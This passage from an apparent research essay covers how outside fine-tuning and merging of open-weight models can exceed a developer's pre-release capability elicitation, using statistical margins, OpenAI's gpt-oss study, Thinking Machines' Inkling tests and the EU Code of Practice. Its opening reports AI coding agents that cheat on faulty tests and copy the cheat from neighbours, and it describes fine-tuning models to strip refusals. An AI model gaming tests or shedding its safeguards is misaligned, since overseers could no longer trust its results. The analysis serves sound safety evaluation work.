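Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. When no one gave warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. Networks with more random links, which carry information further, had somewhat more cheating than clustered ones, but Vaid tested too few networks to be sure of the difference.

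These were coding tasks rather than fine-tuning, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. But agents that search for fine-tuning recipes could spread a false gain in the same way. If one agent trains on test questions and gets an excellent score, the others will see a method that appears to work. If people or agents worked separately, the mistake would stay with whoever made it. Agents in Parameter Golf copied invalid ideas, which suggests that false gains also spread outside the laboratory.

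Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, a cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and 2 after a second warning. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, many warnings about contaminated merges also came this late.

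## What this means for a claim that a model lacks a capability

If a developer tries to elicit a capability and fails, this supports the claim that the model lacks it only if the attempt brought out at least as much ability as the best downstream attempt will. A developer usually has more skill and computing power than the average outsider, so its attempt should beat the average outside attempt. But the best of many outside attempts will also beat that average, perhaps by more than the developer's does.

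### The lead that a run needs

With 1,000 separate attempts and ρ = 0.5, the developer's run must be 2.29 spreads above the average attempt to match the expected best. If the 1,000 attempts instead come in ten rounds of 100, with each round starting from the best model so far and gains halving each round, the required lead rises to 3.54 spreads. Both numbers are illustrations, because nobody has measured ρ for downstream attempts or how fast their gains shrink.

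On the hacking test, with an average of 40% and a spread of 3 points, the run would have to reach 46.9% to match the expected best of separate attempts and 50.6% to match the rounds. Suppose the pass mark is 50% and the developer's best result is 48%. The claim that the model lacks the capability would then hold against separate attempts, whose expected best is below the pass mark, but not against the rounds, which exceed it.

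If the developer makes ten attempts with the popular recipe and no more skill than outsiders have, its best result should be 1.09 spreads above the average. To match the outsiders' best result, the developer has to gain another 1.2 spreads from better data, more computing power and greater skill, or about 2.45 if the outsiders work in rounds.

If the run matches the expected best outside result, the chance that some outside attempt will do better is still roughly one half. For separate attempts, the run needs a lead of about 3.5 spreads to cut that chance to one in twenty. That lead is nearly the same as the average result of the rounds. For the rounds, the run needs a lead of about 5 spreads, if each round's common part is independent of the others.

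A developer can't observe the average outside attempt before release, but it could approximate it by having several small teams fine-tune the model separately on ordinary budgets. It could then compare its main run with the teams' average and spread. If all the teams use one recipe, their spread leaves out the variation they share. The required leads are then 3.24 and 5.01 times that smaller spread.

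### When a new recipe lifts every attempt

High correlation seems to make the developer's task easier. At ρ = 0.9, the required lead over a thousand separate attempts is only 1.02 spreads. But attempts may be so similar because everyone uses the same recipe, and a better one could replace it a month after release. If the new recipe raises the average attempt by Δ, then

expected best = μ + Δ + σ · √(1−ρ) · eₙ

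When the average improves by one spread, the lead that the developer needed also grows by one spread. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 at ρ = 0.5 adds only 0.43 of a spread. The developer can include today's popular recipe in its elicitation run, but not recipes that are developed later.

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in September 2024. The following January, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on data from the new R1 model to make R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is much stronger at mathematics. Alibaba could not have tested its model with that data before releasing it.

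New recipes can raise the best result even if they are no better than the old one on average. Suppose a different recipe becomes popular every six months for two years, and 250 people try each. At ρ = 0.5, the best model should be at least 2.72 spreads above the average, compared with 2.29 if all 1,000 people had used the first recipe. A developer that assumes the correlation is permanent will set too small a margin for a model that people keep using for years.

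### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, published with the model in August 2025, shows how much a single strong run can cover. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They then played the attacker, using the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

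They compared the results with o3's. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the others. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version scored higher than o3.

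The comparison with open models was less favourable. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, scoring 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 on the SecureBio tests. But Wallace and colleagues had not trained the other models the same way, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that the model had not reached High in either field.

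The run is good evidence of what one skilled, well-funded attacker could do in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence of what a community could do later. It followed one laboratory's methods and did not include merges with outside models. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training sets were small and their supporting software simple.

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, none of which added more than four points. The model may have had little ability left to bring out, but ProRL-V2 had also stopped improving until its developers changed the recipe. Another estimate suggests that gpt-oss did have unused ability. By extending a curve, Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises at least once if it had 367 tries at each. Reinforcement learning is good at making occasional successes frequent, so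 later rounds might considerably reduce the number of tries needed.

The study doesn't give the run's lead in spreads either, because it includes no sample of ordinary outside attempts. Outsiders also can't work out how far the result was from OpenAI's limit. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and recommended that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered in advance, but did not disclose them. METR described o3 as close to High. If that is right, a fine-tuned model slightly below o3 has little room to improve before it reaches High.

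### The 2026 test of Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a narrower test before releasing Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. These versions provided no new help with the tasks and performed about as well as existing open-weight models.

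Training a model to comply brings out only the ability that its refusals were hiding. In OpenAI's study, the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not reveal any hidden ability on them. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be as skilled as possible in a dangerous field. Thinking Machines doesn't report doing this with Inkling, so its result is weaker evidence about what determined outsiders could achieve.

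Inkling's size reduces the number of outsiders who can work on it. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. But the company also rents out fine-tuning of the model through its Tinker service, so customers don't need their own hardware. And cutting independent attempts from 1,000 to 100 lowers the best attempt's expected lead over the average only from 3.24 standard deviations to 2.51.

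Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models. In one way this argument is more robust than a claim that the model lacks a capability, because if a new recipe improves every open-weight model equally, Inkling's advantage over its rivals stays the same. The argument weakens if outsiders concentrate on one popular model and produce a long series of fine-tuned versions, each built on the last, while rival models don't improve.

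The marginal risk of each release can also stay small while the total risk grows. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 in 2025. By August 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI had found the open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases could together bring open models to a dangerous level, even if none of them was a clear jump.

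### Do gains accumulate in dangerous domains?

Most of the evidence for cumulative gains comes from mathematics and programming, where anyone can download problems and check the answers. Dangerous fields have fewer public tests and datasets, and without a good test, people can't tell which fine-tune to build on. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds of fine-tuning, each gaining half as much as the one before, beat the best of a thousand separate attempts only if selection accuracy is above about 0.65. This assumes that the best separate model counts even if nobody identifies it. Secrecy also slows cumulative progress, because others can't build on a successful attack model that someone keeps hidden.

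People can select for a dangerous ability without testing for it. Suppose they choose each round's leader by its general programming score, and that this score has a correlation of 0.4 with hacking ability across attempts. Hacking ability will then improve by 40% of what perfect selection for hacking would bring, or about 1.4 spreads after ten rounds at ρ = 0.5.

This is plausible for cyberattacks. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw in gpt-oss were failures to manage time, use tools, follow instructions or persist with a promising approach. Outside developers work on all of these problems because ordinary users want reliable agents. Their improvements could make a model better at hacking even if none of them trains it on a hacking task.

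General progress may help less in biology. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings that a model learns from particular documents. If so, leaving those documents out of the initial training could remove the knowledge without harming general ability, and a lineage that improves only in reasoning would still lack the facts. The company acknowledges that a capable model might work some of them out again. A user can also supply the missing documents in a prompt, so filtering the training data doesn't establish that a model lacks the capability.

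A capable group can get around the lack of public tests and data by doing the hard work privately and publishing the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, divides people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of an AI developer. The framework notes that ordinary users don't need to modify the model if a professional team removes the safeguards and releases the result.

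A group can publish a stronger model without intending harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and releases the new weights. The threat model in OpenAI's study did not cover this case, although the start-up's work could give much weaker actors a better starting point.

Suppose the start-up's model is 2 spreads above the average outside attempt. If a thousand people then fine-tune it separately, with half the original spread and ρ = 0.5, their best result should be about 3.15 spreads above that average. An elicitation run that allowed for only 2.29 spreads would cover the start-up's model but would be too weak to cover the best model built on it.

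Zhang argues that developers should state their assumptions about attackers, including their skill, money and time horizon, before testing a model. For open-weight models, time can substitute for skill and money, because an attacker who waits can download other people's work.

### Hosted fine-tuning

With hosted fine-tuning, each customer can improve a private copy of the model but can't publish its weights or merge them with another customer's. Customers can build on their own earlier work if the service allows it. Otherwise, their attempts are more like the separate attempts in the illustration, where the required lead is 2.29 spreads, than like those of a thousand people working in shared rounds.

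Recipes can still spread, because customers can publish their data and settings. A new recipe could therefore improve every attempt to fine-tune a hosted model at once, as it could with open weights. But the hosted model's provider can test the recipe when it appears, watch for misuse and withdraw access. Customers could train an open-weight model on their hosted model's answers, but this may transfer only part of the ability gained.

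A period of hosted fine-tuning before an open release would also help with the forecast. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages and gathering evidence at each stage. During the hosted stage, a developer could measure the average, spread and correlation of real outside attempts on harmless tasks related to the dangerous ones. People planning an attack would probably avoid a monitored service, so the sample would miss some of the most important cases. An estimate from this sample would still be better than an assumed value for ρ.

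### What risk frameworks require

Tse and colleagues come closest to treating outsiders as a community. In their November 2026 framework, they tell developers to consider a distribution of possible downstream variants instead of one finished system. They set the limit by the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible and explicitly include merging among the changes to assess. They also recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, since the developer can't control use after release.

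The framework gives no method for estimating the upper envelope from a few tests, and its main example of a worst-case test, the OpenAI study, covers one attacker. The framework calls for retesting after material changes in training data, training methods, tools or the form of release. These triggers suit a developer that updates its own model. The framework doesn't clearly call for a new test when somebody else produces a strong fine-tune or a new recipe, although Tse and colleagues do recommend monitoring public derivatives and periodically reviewing the combined effect of successive releases.

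The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about margins and updates. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories to leave a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment and for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires elicitation that matches the abilities of potential attackers, for example through fine-tuning.

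The Code gives no formula for the margin, but it requires companies to name the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for release would fail. A developer could list a public fine-tune that scores above a stated level, or a new recipe that raises the scores of several similar models by more than a stated amount. The Code's examples of monitoring include public leaderboards and software repositories, so the developer would have a reason to look for both.

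The company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if the justification weakens materially. It must also do so at least every six months for its most capable models, unless a model's capabilities have not changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to a model already assessed. The first exception leaves a gap for open weights, because a company might say that its own model has not changed even though a descendant of that model has become much stronger. Tse and colleagues note that under EU rules, someone who changes a model significantly can become its provider, which may move part of the responsibility to the fine-tuner.

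The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that attackers can fine-tune open-weight models for harmful uses without oversight, and that highly motivated attackers are a concern even if most users lack the skill or incentive to do this. These warnings support testing modified models, but the report imposes no requirements and doesn't specify how far ahead of outsiders a developer's own test should be.

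### A fixed margin or repeated tests

A fixed margin turns the required lead into a rule that a developer can apply before release:

margin = (required lead − achieved lead) · σ

The developer adds the margin to its own best score and checks that the total is still below the pass mark. On the hacking test, a run that scores 46% has a lead of 2 spreads. If the required lead is 3.54 spreads, the margin is 4.6 points and the total is 50.6%. This is above the pass mark of 50%, so the claim fails even though the developer's own model scored four points below the mark.

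The case for a fixed margin is strongest for open weights, because the developer can't undo the release if a later test goes badly. A margin applies to unknown fine-tunes as well as published ones. A developer that commits to the margin before testing has less freedom to decide afterwards that a disappointing result is close enough.

The right size for the margin is hard to choose. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds require a lead of about 2.2 spreads if each round keeps 20% of the previous spread, but about 7.9 if it keeps 80%. On the hacking test, these leads correspond to 46.6% and 63.7%. A margin that covers the second case could block many harmless releases, and one based on the first could be far too small. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* includes among its open research questions how to estimate the greatest risk after release, given an attacker's time, data and effort.

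Repeated testing replaces some of these assumptions with observations. A developer can apply new recipes to its base model, test merges and search public fine-tunes for strong ones, including those with few downloads. Testing is particularly useful for a hosted model, because the provider can restrict access when a result comes too close to the pass mark. After a bad result for an open-weight model, the developer can still warn defenders, persuade hosting sites to remove a dangerous version and delay its next release, but copies will remain in circulation.

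Six months may be too long to wait before the first retest. Nvidia's reasoning models came out two to four months apart, so outsiders working at that pace could complete two or three rounds of fine-tuning in six months. If gains halve each round, two rounds produce 75% of the eventual total and three produce 88%. Testing monthly at first, then less often as gains shrink, would fit this pattern better than testing every six months.

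For open weights, the margin has to be large enough at the time of release, and repeated tests mainly help developers set the margin for the next release. A developer can start by running several rounds of fine-tuning itself before release. If successive rounds add 4, 2 and 1 points, continued halving would add about one more point in total. If they add 4, 4 and 4, the developer has no good basis for an upper limit. Even shrinking gains are only a guide, because a new recipe can start another series of gains.

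Developers could also check old forecasts against what outsiders later achieved. Under the EU Code, a safety margin should take into account, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments. OpenAI's gpt-oss has been public for sixteen months. Running the 2025 tests on its strongest current fine-tunes and merges, with safeguards against contamination, would show how far outsiders have gone beyond OpenAI's own run, if at all. Repeating this for other released models would let developers base a margin on actual gaps.
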